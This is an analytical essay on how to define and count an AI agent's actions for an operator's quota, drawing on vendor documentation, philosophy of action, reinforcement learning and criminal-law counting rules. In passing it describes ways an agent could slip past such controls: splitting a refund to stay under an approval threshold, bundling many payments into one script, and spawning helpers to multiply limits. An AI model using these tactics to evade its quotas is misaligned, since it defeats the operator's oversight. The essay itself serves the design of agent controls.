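# Counting an AI agent's actions for a quota

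## Why a quota on an agent's actions needs a unit

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, with software around it that carries out the calls. Companies use agents to answer customers, maintain code and run servers, sometimes without a person approving each step. An operator who allows this may set a quota, which is a cap on how many units the agent may use in a stated period without fresh approval. A quota of "no more than 20 actions a day" is incomplete until someone defines an action, because the same job can count as 1 action or 120, depending on where in the system actions are counted.

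### From an instruction to a service call

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle for agents that run on Claude, the company's AI model. The model receives an instruction and a list of the tools it may use. It then produces a model response, which is one completed output containing text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a request to run a tool, such as a search, a script or a payment. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next response. The loop continues until a response contains no tool call.

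In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks an agent to fix some failing software tests. The first response calls a tool that runs the tests, and three fail. The second makes two calls to read two files. The third edits one file and runs the tests again, and the fourth reports success in a sentence of plain text. That makes four model responses and five tool calls.

Many tools act on outside systems, such as a payment provider or a mail server. A service call is one request that reaches such a system, whether the model sent it directly or a script did. A single script can make many service calls, because the model can write an instruction once and have the script repeat it for every customer on a list.

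### How much, as against what

A quota limits how much an agent may do of what its permissions allow. In GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance, the owner of a code repository declares every kind of change the agent may make, and the software blocks anything else. An agent with permission to close issues (the entries in a repository's list of bugs and requests) can close one or a thousand unless a quota limits the number.

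*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents that manage clusters of servers, includes both controls. Under its grid of permissions, an agent on live systems may read freely, needs approval to change something, and may not delete anything. Each agent also has separate budgets for tool calls, changes per time window, money and tokens (the fragments of text in which providers measure model use).

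*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy separately from permission. Two agents may both have permission to make a payment, while one waits for approval and the other pays on its own "within a bounded authority envelope". A quota can set that boundary by letting the agent act alone up to the cap and leaving further actions for a person to decide.

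### What existing caps count

Developers already cap what agents do, but they count in different units. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents has a setting called `max_turns`, and OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn as "one AI invocation (including any tool calls that might occur)", so each model response counts once, however many tools it calls. Another setting, `max_tool_calls`, limits the "total calls to built-in tools" in one response from OpenAI's API, and OpenAI says the system ignores any further attempts.

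GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a cap on results. The agent cannot write to the repository directly. It files requests, and a separate job with write permission carries them out, up to a maximum for each kind. The defaults are 1 new issue, 1 comment, 10 closed pull requests (proposed code changes), 5 calls to add labels, and no limit on code-scanning alerts. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on dollars, tokens and working time, but not on actions.

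Anthropic has described even a single setting, `max_turns`, in two ways. In one version of its documentation, it states that the setting "counts tool-use turns only". In another, it tells developers to count every turn with tool calls and add one for the final text. The test-repair job has three turns with tool calls, so a cap of 3 is enough under the first description, but under the second the final text needs a fourth turn and the run ends in an error without a final report.

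The word "action" is already used as a commercial unit. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) sets the price of a standard action by one of the company's agents at 20 credits. Salesforce's help pages, as quoted in *Salesforce Agentforce Credits & Cost Model*, define actions as "the functions the AI agent uses to get information or perform tasks". Looking up an article therefore costs the same as updating a customer's record, though handing the customer over to a human is free.

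A quota also needs an aggregation boundary, which is the set of sessions, agents, accounts and hours whose actions the operator counts toward it. Docker makes all the agents in a run share one quota, because otherwise an agent could start N helpers and use N times the limit. However, each new session starts with a full quota.

### Forty refunds

Suppose a shop's operator gives its support agent a list of 40 customers and tells it to send each one a 50-euro refund and an email. The agent's first model response contains a single tool call, which runs a script the agent has just written. The script sends 40 refund requests to the payment service and 40 messages to the mail service. The agent's second response reports that the job is done.

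Each refund request creates a refund record and changes the customer's order, and each email creates a record of the sent message. The 80 service calls therefore create or change 120 records. These are state changes, meaning differences between a system's records before and after the agent acted. The shop's quota is 20 actions a day.

| Unit | Count | Within a quota of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1 | Yes |
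| Model responses | 2 | Yes |
| Tool calls | 1 | Yes |
| Service calls | 80 | No |
| Changed records | 120 | No |
| Euros refunded | 2,000 | Needs a cap in euros |

If a shop limits its AI agent to 20 actions and the agent issues 40 refunds through one tool call, people can disagree about whether it kept to its quota. An operator who counts refunds will find twice the limit, while the developer who built the agent can count one tool call in the log. Both have read the record correctly, but the shop lacks a counting rule, which is a written rule for which events count, how many units each counts as, and who or what does the counting.

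The timing of the check matters as much as the choice of unit. Docker checks its limits between turns and does not interrupt a tool that has already started. If the shop's software counted refunds that way, it would detect the breach only after the script had paid the fortieth customer.

### What the operator wants to limit

The right row of the table depends on why the shop wanted a quota. There are at least five plausible reasons, and they favour different units.

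One purpose of a quota is to stop runaway loops. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more; at that rate the fifth generation has 243 agents. By default GitHub lets a workflow assign only one new agent, so each generation has just one. (GitHub is less consistent about workflows that start other workflows. *Rate Limiting Controls* gives a default maximum of 1, while *Safe Outputs* gives 3.) Within a single agent, model responses are a better unit than tool calls, because every pass through the loop produces a response. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent that keeps producing empty or repeated plans may never advance its budget counters, so nothing guarantees that it will stop. The refund job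 produced two responses, so by this standard it is well within its quota, as it should be.

A quota meant to control cost should be set in money. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a per-cycle limit to catch a single runaway loop, a per-task limit to catch work that piles up inside one request, and a daily limit to catch use that stays high. It adds a separate cap on tool calls because the operator pays for each call twice, once to the outside service and again for the tokens the model uses to process the result. Docker's dollar ceiling counts only the price of model responses, so it would not include the 2,000 euros that the shop refunded.

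A quota can also keep an agent from producing more work than people can check. GitHub advises maintainers, "Match your production rate to your available review bandwidth." It reports that those who found the default pace too high slowed the agent down rather than switching it off. For this purpose, the unit is whatever a reviewer has to open and judge. The refund job could count as 1 item if someone reads the script before it runs, 40 if someone checks the refunds afterwards, or 80 if they read the emails too.

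*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes two direct measures of the demand on people: the total number of human interventions on tasks that the agent completes, and the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* interventions each. A low total means less work for reviewers. It is less welcome to an operator who worries about the share of choices made without a person, because an agent that never asks for human input has a total of zero and makes every choice alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "autonomy" in this sense, to mean how independently an agent acts without human intervention.

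To limit that share, the shop would have to count choices, which leave little trace in a log. In the refund job, a person chose the customers and the amount, so the agent decided only the script and perhaps the wording of the email. If the instruction had been "refund whoever deserves it", the agent might have chosen the same 40 people and produced the same 80 service calls and 120 changed records, but it would also have made at least 40 decisions about who gets money.

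Possible harm is the hardest of the five to put a number on. The relevant quantity is impact: how much an action alters what matters, compared with what would have happened without it. Twenty database lookups and twenty payments are equal in number and in little else. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a governance proposal for military agents, approaches harm through irreversibility. It gives every tool call *a* a score ι(*a*) from 0, for something fully reversible such as a database query, to 1, for something fully irreversible such as transmitting a weapons release authorization. The software keeps a running total,

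I_C(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(a_t),

and when the total reaches the budget set by the commander, the agent must pause until a human re-authorizes it. This is much closer to what a worried operator cares about than a bare count. It still depends on what makes up one call, though. No call can score above 1, so the refund script would use at most one point, while the same work in 80 separate calls could use up to 80.

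### Budgets with several parts

Since no single unit serves all these purposes, some recent proposals split the budget. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, writes about software development and treats autonomy as a "budgeted privilege". Each task draws on at least three limited resources. One is money and computing power. Another is tolerance for failure, which covers how bad a failure would be, how far it would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. The last is human attention, including the time people spend on clarifying, reviewing and approving. A plan is feasible only if it stays within all three budgets, and the operator should choose the plan that maximises

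E[V] − λC − μE[L] − νH,

where V is the value of the finished work, C its cost, L the loss from failures and H the human attention it takes. E marks an expected value, and the organisation sets the weights λ, μ and ν for itself.

That formula does not include the number of actions. Bhati distrusts such counts because developers can split or merge commits (saved sets of code changes) and an agent can raise the number of pull requests by making many small ones. Bhati's preferred unit of output is a change that has passed every check its type requires. The scheme is a proposal and has not been tested in an experiment. Setting the weights will probably be difficult, because someone has to decide how many euros an hour of a reviewer's attention is worth, and how many to assign to a small chance of a serious failure.

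Bilal and colleagues divide the budget into tool calls, tokens, time and risk. The first three are running totals. Every tool call has a cost, every step uses tokens and seconds, and the agent must stop or hand over to a person when a total exceeds its limit. The risk limit applies to each change separately. The estimated probability that a change breaks a policy or a safety condition must stay below a ceiling ε, and the formula doesn't add these probabilities together. With ε at 1 per cent, 40 independent changes with risks just under the ceiling would all pass, although the chance that at least one of them breaks a policy or a safety condition is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent.

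Bilal and colleagues offer their equations as a vocabulary for comparing systems, and leave whoever deploys an agent to set ε and the cost of a call. Each part of the budget therefore still needs a unit. For example, a shop that counted every tool call as one unit would count the refund script as one unit.

A count can misrepresent an agent's work in two ways. Bundling is putting more work into one counted unit, as when the support agent put 40 refunds and 40 emails into one script. Splitting is dividing one piece of work into several actions, each below a threshold, as when an agent pays a 200-euro refund in four parts because any refund above 100 euros needs approval.

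An agent can bundle actions into a script without intending to evade a quota, because a script is the quick way to do 40 identical jobs. If the support agent had made a separate tool call for each refund and each email, with one call per model response, it would have used 80 tool calls and 81 model responses to send customers the same money and the same emails.

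## When two descriptions name one action

If an agent refunds 40 customers with one tool call, are the call and the refunds the same action or different ones? Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about when two descriptions pick out the same action, a question they call act individuation. Their examples mostly involve light switches, guns and poisoned water. An operator mostly can't get a count from these theories, but the reasons why are useful to anyone who has to write a quota.

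### One action with many descriptions

Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, traces the debate to a question from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man moves his arm up and down. By doing so he operates a pump, refills the water supply of a house and poisons the people who live there. Has he performed four actions or one? Anscombe answered one, because in those circumstances moving his arm is operating the pump, and operating the pump is poisoning the household.

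Anscombe was mainly interested in intention. In a variation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the man's energetic pumping also scares a squirrel, which he does not mean to do. On Anscombe's view, he still performs only one action, which is intentional under the description "pumping water" and unintentional under the description "scaring a squirrel".

The American philosopher Donald Davidson defended the same position in papers he published from 1963 onwards. In an example from *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler outside. Davidson holds that the man has done one thing, which we can describe in four ways. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* states the position as a rule: if a person Fs by Ging, then her act of Fing is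 her act of Ging.

Davidson's main argument concerns a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. If the killing were a separate action from the movement of her hand, the movement would have to cause the killing, so the queen would have caused herself to kill the king. But once she had moved her hand, she had done everything needed to bring about his death. The movement caused the death, which is not an action of hers. Calling the movement "a killing" describes it by one of its effects.

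The same reasoning applies to every action that someone performs by doing something else. Davidson therefore concludes that the only actions are primitive ones, which people do directly, and that these are movements of the body. "We never do more than move our bodies", he writes, and the rest is up to nature. (He interprets "movement" generously enough to include standing still, and leaves mental acts such as deciding for another occasion.)

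The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby prefers to separate a person's action from the things the person did. Mary performed one action, and the things she did include flipping the switch and turning on the light. This way of talking suits the refund job, where the agent performed one action and refunding customer 17 was one of the things it did.

### A new action for each property

Alvin Goldman, another American philosopher, rejected the one-action view in *A Theory of Human Action* in 1970. For Goldman, to act is to have a certain kind of property at a certain time, such as the property of mowing one's lawn. Pfeifer sets out the theory in a notation where [x, P, t] stands for agent x having property P at time t. The test for identity is then

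[x, P, t] = [y, R, t′] if and only if x = y, P = R and t = t′.

Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, because someone can flip a switch that is connected to nothing. They are therefore different actions by Goldman's test, even when one finger movement does both.

The two actions are clearly related, but Goldman could not say that they were identical, so he had to explain the relation. He called it generation and distinguished four kinds.

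| Kind of generation | How one action generates another | Example from the debate | In the refund job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The first has an effect that the agent gets credit for | Flipping a switch generates turning on the light | Sending the tool call generates refunding customer 17 |
| Conventional | A rule makes the first count as the second | Extending an arm from a car window generates signalling a turn | Issuing the refund generates settling the complaint, under the shop's rules |
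| Simple | The circumstances make the first count as the second | Jumping 6 feet 3 inches generates outjumping George, who jumped 6 feet | Refunding 40 customers generates refunding more than yesterday |
| Augmentation | A fuller description adds a manner or circumstance | Running a mile generates running it at 8 miles per hour | Refunding customer 17 generates refunding customer 17 at noon |

Goldman draws these relations as a tree, with a basic act at the bottom and the acts it generates above. In the refund job, the tool call would be at the bottom and 40 refunds and 40 emails would branch from it.

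His case against the one-action view relies partly on the word "by". We can say that John lit the room by flipping a switch, but not that he flipped the switch by lighting the room. Identity holds in both directions, so if A is B, then B is A. If "by" relates two actions in only one direction, then they cannot be identical.

Davidson's account of the queen suggests a reply. He treats "the queen killed the king by pouring poison in his ear" as equivalent to "the queen poured poison in the king's ear, thus causing his death". On this reading, "by" has a direction because the pouring caused the death, and the death is not a second action. Pfeifer doubts that "by" always runs one way. He sees no contradiction between "he signalled by raising his arm" and "he raised his arm by signalling", although the two sentences differ in meaning. Davidson's reply seems stronger because it explains why most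 people hear a direction in "by".

Goldman also argues from causes. When John kills Smith by pulling a trigger, pulling the trigger causes the gun to fire. If the pulling and the killing are one action, then killing Smith also causes the gun to fire, which sounds false. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a set of notes for a philosophy seminar, gives the obvious reply that the sentence is strange but true, because the killing consisted in pulling the trigger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a similar case. It sounds wrong to say that a man married his widow, but he did, before she was a widow.

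Pfeifer adds that the same example is a problem for Goldman. Under Goldman's definition of causal generation, the killing consists in John's causing Smith's death. What John did to cause the death was pull the trigger, so it is hard to see how the killing and the pulling differ.

The usual complaint against Goldman is that he multiplies actions needlessly. On his view, a man who pumps water at noon while smiling performs three actions, because he has three properties: pumping, pumping at noon and pumping while smiling. Goldman replies that he believes in no action that his opponents deny. If a man turns on a light by flipping a switch, both sides agree that he flipped the switch and that he turned on the light, and dispute only whether those were the same action. *Act individuation and basic acts* points out that this answers the charge that Goldman has invented strange entities, but not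 the charge that he counts too many. It suggests that perhaps common sense is a poor guide to how many actions someone has performed.

A metaphysician can accept that each true description names a separate action, but this view is unworkable for counting actions against a quota. An agent could use up its allowance merely because someone described its work in more detail.

### The time of a killing

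Suppose that Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies of the wound at midnight. (Pfeifer borrows the names from Davidson and Goldman.) The death comes twelve hours after the shooting, but it sounds false to say that it comes twelve hours after the killing. If the shooting and the killing stand in different relations to the death, they seem to be different events.

In Davidson's example, a murderer poisons the water tank of a spaceship while it is still on Earth, and the traveller drinks from it on reaching Mars. Davidson accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that the murderer has killed the traveller long before the traveller dies. We resist saying so because we don't normally describe an act by an effect until the effect has happened. Similarly, a man may become a grandfather after he has died, and the child's birth does not make him a different man.

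He later refined this answer with a case in which Arthur hides a time bomb on an aeroplane. "Arthur destroyed the aeroplane" describes two events, Arthur's action and the destruction it caused. Arthur's action has a single date, the moment he planted the bomb. "When did Arthur destroy the aeroplane?" is harder to answer because a full answer needs the dates of both events.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, Irving Thalberg and Carl Ginet looked for a position between Davidson's and Goldman's. Their shared idea, as Ulatowski (2008) describes it in *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?*, is that some actions are sequences of events that include both a bodily movement and some of its effects. Ginet pictures a core action with outer layers of consequence or circumstance. On this view, the killing of Alvin would begin at noon and end at midnight. The shooting would be the first part of the killing,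 neither identical to it nor wholly separate from it.

This handles the timing well, but it means that Donald is still killing Alvin in the evening, when Donald may be asleep. Davidson considers the same suggestion for the queen and rejects it because, once she has poured the poison, she has nothing more to do and only the poison's effect remains.

Ulatowski raises a different problem, about which events are parts of the same action. Simpson cooks dinner on Monday and attends a conference two weeks later. Neither is a means to the other and they serve no common purpose, but Ulatowski argues that Ginet's account could still treat them as parts of one action. Anyone who counts whole actions therefore needs a rule for which events to group together.

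The date of an action matters for a daily quota. An agent might send a refund request a minute before midnight, and the bank might credit the customer the next morning. An operator choosing between Davidson's two dates should use the date of the request to limit what the agent does, or the date of the payment to limit how much money leaves the account each day.

### Three counts of the refund job

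To apply these theories to an AI agent, we need a substitute for bodily movement. The nearest equivalent is producing an output that contains a tool call, since the agent does everything else by doing that. Davidson also requires that an action be intentional under some description. Whether AI models have intentions is a separate dispute. For the counts below, we need only assume that we can say which things the agent did by doing other things.

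The table compares the script with the slower method of 80 separate calls. It leaves out the agent's closing report.

| Theory | One script | 80 separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| One action, many descriptions (Anscombe, Davidson) | 1 | 80 |
| One action per property (Goldman) | At least 84 | At least 160 |
| A whole with parts (Thomson, Thalberg, Ginet) | 1 whole, or 80 overlapping actions | 80, or 1 if they form a larger whole |

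Goldman's count of 84 actions consists of sending the call, running the script, refunding each of 40 customers, emailing each of them, refunding the whole list and spending 2,000 euros. The count has no upper limit, because refunding customer 17 at noon would be another action. In the slower version, each of the 80 calls generates at least one refund or email, so the calls and what they generate add up to at least 160 actions.

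The 80 actions in the bottom row overlap because each refund and each email contains the same tool call plus its own consequence. Adding them up would count that call 80 times. Ulatowski finds the same nesting in Ginet's treatment of the light switch, where turning on the light contains flipping the switch, which contains moving a finger.

The one-action theory has the strongest arguments of the three, but its count is the least useful to a worried shopkeeper. It matches the count a developer gets from the tool calls in the log, and it falls from 80 to 1 when the agent writes a script.

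### What people say when asked

Philosophers on all sides have claimed support from common sense, usually without checking. Goldman wrote that he wanted to capture our ordinary conception of an action as closely as possible. Ulatowski tested that conception on 75 undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes at Weber State University.

Each student read one of two stories, assigned at random. In both, Smith's job is to pump water to a house, and Jones tells him that someone has found a way to put a substance in the water. Smith answers that he doesn't care and just wants to earn his pay. In one story the substance is a poison, and the healthy occupants drink the water and die. In the other it is an antibiotic, which saves occupants with severe infections. Ulatowski then asked whether operating the pump was "the same thing" as poisoning (or saving) the occupants, or distinct from it.

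Sixty-one per cent of the students who read about the poison said that pumping and poisoning were the same thing, while 87 per cent of those who read about the antibiotic said that pumping and saving were distinct. A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (χ² = 17.613, p < 0.001). Ulatowski concludes that people divide up actions differently depending on whether the result is good or bad, so no theory that applies one test to every case can match their intuitions.

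This was a small study with one pair of stories. Students who wanted to blame Smith for the deaths may have said "the same thing" to deny him an excuse, without holding any view about the number of his actions. Ulatowski also asked about two descriptions of one episode, which is different from asking how many refunds an agent issued. Still, the result is a reason not to leave the count to a reviewer's judgement after the event. If the outcome affects whether people see one action or two, a reviewer could count the same script's actions differently after a disaster than after a successful day.

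### A number needs a concept

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the German logician Gottlob Frege explained why a request to count can have no answer if it doesn't specify what to count. Someone who is handed a stone and asked for its weight knows what to do, but someone who is handed a pile of playing cards and asked for its number has to ask what to count, because the same pile may be one pack and 52 cards. Frege concluded that a number belongs to a concept, such as "card in this pile", rather than to the pile itself, and is the number of things that fall under that concept.

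Frege required that a concept used for counting clearly determine what falls under it and not allow us to divide those things arbitrarily into more of the same. "Red thing" doesn't meet the second requirement, because we can cut a red cloth into as many red pieces as we like, but "card" does, because half a card is not a card.

"Action" is more like "red thing", in that it doesn't settle what counts as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Michael Thompson, in which a person intentionally pushes a stone from one point to another. It seems that the person also intentionally pushed it halfway, a quarter of the way, and so on without end. Actions can also be combined. Davidson allows events to have parts scattered through time, so that if he dropped a saucer of mud last night and drops another tonight, there are two droppings and a third event made up of both.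 If every selection from 40 refunds makes up an event in this way, the refunds alone give 2⁴⁰ − 1 events, more than a trillion.

Davidson knew that his theory did not explain how to count events. He writes that we cannot say how many events have occurred since midnight, any more than we can say how many material objects are in a room. We can count only events of a particular kind, such as rings of a bell or eclipses of the moon. He had proposed a general test for identity, that events are the same if and only if they have the same causes and the same effects, but he withdrew it after the philosopher W. V. Quine objected that it was circular. Even with a sound test, we could only determine whether two descriptions name the same event.

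Pfeifer defends Davidson throughout his book, but ends it by saying that Anscombe's question has no correct numerical answer as it stands. The answer depends partly on why someone is counting. A man who walks through a park for exercise may count one walk, while a city employee studying how people use the park counts two, one through the gardens and one along the forest trail. The answer also depends on the kind of event. Composing an advertising jingle has no clear beginning, because the humming and false starts might count, but a performance of the jingle runs from the first note to the last.

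An operator can mostly avoid the philosophical debate about identity by stipulating a concept and counting what falls under it, but the refund job shows that the debate can still change the total. Suppose the operator stipulates "act of refunding a customer". On Davidson's view, refunding customer 17 and refunding customer 18 were the same act, sending the tool call, so the script performed one act of refunding. Goldman would count 40, because refunding customer 17 and refunding customer 18 are different properties.

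A quota can avoid this problem by counting something other than actions, such as requests or records. When one shot kills two people, we can argue about the number of killings, but there was one shot and there were two deaths. Similarly, the payment service received 40 refund requests and created 40 refund records whichever theory of action is correct. Software can therefore apply the quota without relying on any of those theories. The rule must still define which records are duplicates, so that one refund listed under both a customer's name and a payment number counts once.

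### Counting decisions instead

A quota could instead count the agent's decisions. This is attractive because the decision to refund everyone on a list is the same whether the agent uses one script or 80 calls.

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains how one decision can cover so much. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that an intention settles what a person will do, while a desire does not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone may want clean teeth and know that this requires a dentist, but will not set off until they intend to go. Bratman also observed that plans are usually partial. A person decides to take a trip and works out the train and hotel later, without reconsidering whether to go unless something important changes. Likewise, an agent that adopts a plan to issue the 40 refunds on a list has already decided to make every payment,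 and has only details left to decide, such as the wording of the email.

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave this idea a mathematical form for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They defined an option as a course of action with three components: the states in which the program may start it, a policy that selects each step while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each state. A primitive action is an option that always stops after one step. In one of their demonstrations, a program moves around a grid of four rooms. It can choose a single step in any direction or an option that takes it to a doorway.

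If an option *o* starts in state *s* and runs for *k* steps, its value is

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)],

where r₁ to rₖ are the rewards at each step, γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less, and V(s′) is the value of the state in which the option ends. E marks an expected value. The program makes one choice, but the formula still includes the result of every step and the time they all took. A quota that counted only choices would throw that information away, and would charge the same for a decision to refund 40 customers as for a decision to refund 40,000.

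The number of choices also depends on which options the program has. A program that can choose only single steps might need a dozen choices to cross two rooms. With options for reaching doorways it might need two, and with an option called "go to the goal" it would need one, although it could follow the same path in all three cases. An option's policy can also choose among other options, so there may be decisions at several levels at once.

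The count is even less certain when an agent can reconsider an option before finishing it. Sutton, Precup and Singh showed that a program can do better by checking at each step whether to continue its current option, and dropping it when a better one is available. If every check counts as a decision, an option that runs for 40 steps may contain 40 decisions, most of them to carry on.

An AI agent that makes its refund and email calls one at a time can notice a mistake after any call and stop. If it uses the script, it has no chance to do so between the first refund and the fortieth. A quota that counted every chance to reconsider as a decision would therefore count more decisions when the agent could catch an error after three refunds, which would encourage it to use the script.

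Decisions are easier to count when the operator names the question the agent has to decide, such as "Should this customer receive a refund?" An agent choosing whom to refund decides this once for each customer it considers, including those it turns down. If the software requires the agent to record a verdict for each customer before any money moves, the operator can count the verdicts. That count measures how much discretion the agent used, but the operator would still need a separate count of refunds or euros to know what the agent did with it.

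## How courts and regulators count acts

Courts and regulators have to settle on a number of actions because years in prison or billions of dollars may depend on it, while philosophers can leave the number open until someone explains why they are counting. Courts and regulators have had to count drug sales, insured losses and stock-market orders, and in each field people have argued over whether to count one large thing or several small ones.

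### Two drug sales, three offences

In American criminal law, the unit of prosecution is whatever counts as one offence under a statute. Someone who commits two units can receive two punishments. A standard case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Blockburger v. United States* (1932). Blockburger sold ten grains of morphine. Shortly after he delivered them, the same buyer paid for another eight grains, which Blockburger delivered the next day. One section of the Narcotic Act prohibited selling the drug except in or from its original stamped package, and another prohibited selling it without the buyer's written order on an official form.

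The jury convicted Blockburger of three offences. The first sale counted as one offence, because the morphine did not come from a stamped package. The second sale counted as two, because the morphine again did not come from a stamped package and the sale also lacked a written order. The trial court imposed five years in prison and a $2,000 fine for each offence, with consecutive prison terms, for a total of 15 years and $6,000.

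Blockburger argued that he had committed only one offence. He said that two sales to the same buyer with almost no gap between them were a single continuing offence, and that the second sale was a single offence even if it broke two rules. If he had won both arguments, he would have faced five years in prison and a $2,000 fine.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the first argument because the Act punished each sale, not the business of selling drugs. The first sale ended when the buyer received the morphine, and the second began with a new bargain. The Court contrasted Blockburger's sales with living with more than one woman as husband and wife, which it had treated as one offence in an earlier case because such an arrangement naturally lasts over time. It compared the sales to the cutting of mail bags. A thief who slashed several bags in one go committed a separate offence for each, because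 Congress had meant to protect every bag.

For the second argument, the Court applied a rule now known as the Blockburger test. When one act breaks two provisions, it counts as two offences if each provision requires proof of a fact that the other does not. One sale made two offences because a prosecutor could prove that the stamped package was missing without mentioning the written order, and vice versa. Unlike Goldman's count of actions, this count can't grow without limit, because selling morphine at noon is a further offence only if Congress has passed a law against it.

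In *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that the total sentence seemed "unduly severe" but left any change to Congress. It took the same approach in *Gore v. United States* (1958), upholding three consecutive prison terms for a single sale that broke three provisions. The provisions shared one purpose, but Congress had enacted them at different times and attached a separate punishment to each.

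### Two women on one trip

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Bell v. United States* (1955) is closer to the refund script. Bell took two women across a state line in one vehicle on a single trip. The Mann Act made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to transport "any woman or girl" between states for prostitution. Bell pleaded guilty to two counts, one for each woman, and received two consecutive terms of two and a half years. He then argued that he had committed only one offence.

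The court of appeals accepted that there had been a single act of transportation but still counted two offences, reasoning that Bell must have had a separate unlawful purpose for each woman. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. The majority held that Congress could have made each woman a separate unit but had not clearly done so, and that skilled lawyers could reasonably defend either reading. Where Congress leaves the unit unclear, courts should choose the reading with the milder punishment.

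Three justices dissented. They thought the Act was meant to protect each woman from exploitation, so each woman should count as a separate offence. They wrote that Congress surely did not intend to make things easier for someone who transported women "by the bus load". On the majority's reading, transporting two women on one trip was one offence, but transporting them on separate trips would presumably have been two. Similarly, if an operator counts each run of a script as one action, an agent uses less of its quota by putting many operations in one script.

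Resolving how the number of women affects the count left the unit unsettled for the rest of the Act. An opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCray v. U.S.* (1972) raised two further questions. The first was whether a man who repeatedly persuades the same woman to move between states has induced her once or several times. The second was whether each crossing of a state line is a new offence when the two travel around the country in one continuous enterprise.

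The legal philosopher Michael Moore applied the debate about act individuation to such problems in *Act and Crime* (1993). His view, which is close to Davidson's, is that an action is a bodily movement caused by an act of will. The US Constitution forbids punishing someone twice for the same offence, and Moore separates two questions within that ban. The first is whether two offences are the same type of wrong, as in the dispute over the stamped package and the written order. The second is how many instances of one type there were, as in Bell's case. Most people would reject the answer that counting bodily movements gives to the second question, since they would count two murders when one bomb kills two people.

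### One act or several in German law

Under Germany's rules on concurrence of offences, the sentence for someone who has broken several laws, or one law several times, depends first on whether the person did so through one act or several.

Section 52 of the criminal code, which the University of Nottingham's *Multiplicity of criminal offences* gives in English, covers a single act. The court imposes one sentence, under whichever of the broken laws carries the most severe penalty. Section 53, in the University of Nottingham's *Joint sentence following multiple convictions*, covers several acts, for which the court combines the individual sentences into an aggregate. The method is in section 54, translated in Lewik's *Fixing of aggregate sentence*. The court takes the most severe individual sentence and increases it, but must stay below the sum. For fixed prison terms s₁ to sₙ, the aggregate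 S must satisfy

max(s₁, …, sₙ) < S < s₁ + … + sₙ, and S ≤ 15 years.

Three five-year terms would therefore combine into more than five years but less than the 15 that Blockburger received. A wrong count changes the sentence less under this formula than under simple addition, because each extra act adds less than its full term.

According to teaching notes from the University of Bonn, a single act gets the milder treatment because breaking several laws through one act involves less wrongdoing and guilt than breaking them through independent acts. In one example, a terrorist fires several shots into a crowd, killing three people and badly injuring two. The notes classify the shooting as several acts but mark the point as disputed.

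*BGH GSSt 2/93, GSSt 3/93* (1994), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), dealt with a doctor who had billed health insurers for costs he had invented or doubled. He submitted 21 such bills, one each quarter, between 1980 and 1985, and caused losses of at least 1.13 million marks. He had decided on the scheme before he began and meant to continue for as long as he could. Under a doctrine German courts had developed themselves, the trial court counted all 21 bills as one "continued act" because they carried out a single plan.

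Unlike Blockburger, the doctor wanted a higher count, because if each of the 21 bills was a separate act, the time limit for prosecuting the older ones had already passed. If they were all one act, the time limit started only with the last bill.

The Bundesgerichtshof abandoned the doctrine for fraud and for the sexual offences in a companion case, partly because an offender's plan had proved a poor way to mark where an offence ended. Courts had allowed offenders to extend their original plan at any time before the last act ended, and in one case had combined 27 years of tax evasion into a single offence. Combining acts also had effects that contradicted other parts of the law. It lowered the maximum sentence, extended the time limits for prosecution, and could add many small amounts of a drug into a quantity that made the crime more serious.

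The judges also rejected the argument that the continued act reflected how people see such conduct in everyday life. They held that whether several pieces of behaviour count as one act is a normative decision, which courts must make by reference to the offence in question. They saw nothing strange in convicting a person of 100 offences if that person had committed 100.

An operator who counted an agent's plans would run into the same problem as with the doctor's bills. If a shop's agent adopts a standing plan to refund every late parcel, the plan still counts as one after a year of refunds. A shop that also uses its quota count to set the agent's bill or judge its error rate may find that grouping actions in a way that works for one purpose is wrong for the others.

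A second German ruling joined acts because they overlapped. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *BGH GSSt 4/17* (2017), a dealer drove to Bremen six times in nine months to collect at least 100 grams of cocaine. The supplier gave him each batch on credit, and the dealer paid for it when he collected the next. The trial court counted six offences, and the panel that first heard the appeal agreed. It considered a drive to settle an old debt too minor a part of a drug deal to join two deals into one.

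The larger panel that settled the question disagreed. The code does not define "the same act", and earlier rulings required only that the conduct making up two offences overlap. Each drive after the first served two deals, since the dealer was paying for one batch and collecting another. When the Bundesgerichtshof (2018) returned to the case, it applied this reasoning from the second trip onwards, so the drives linked all six deals in a chain.

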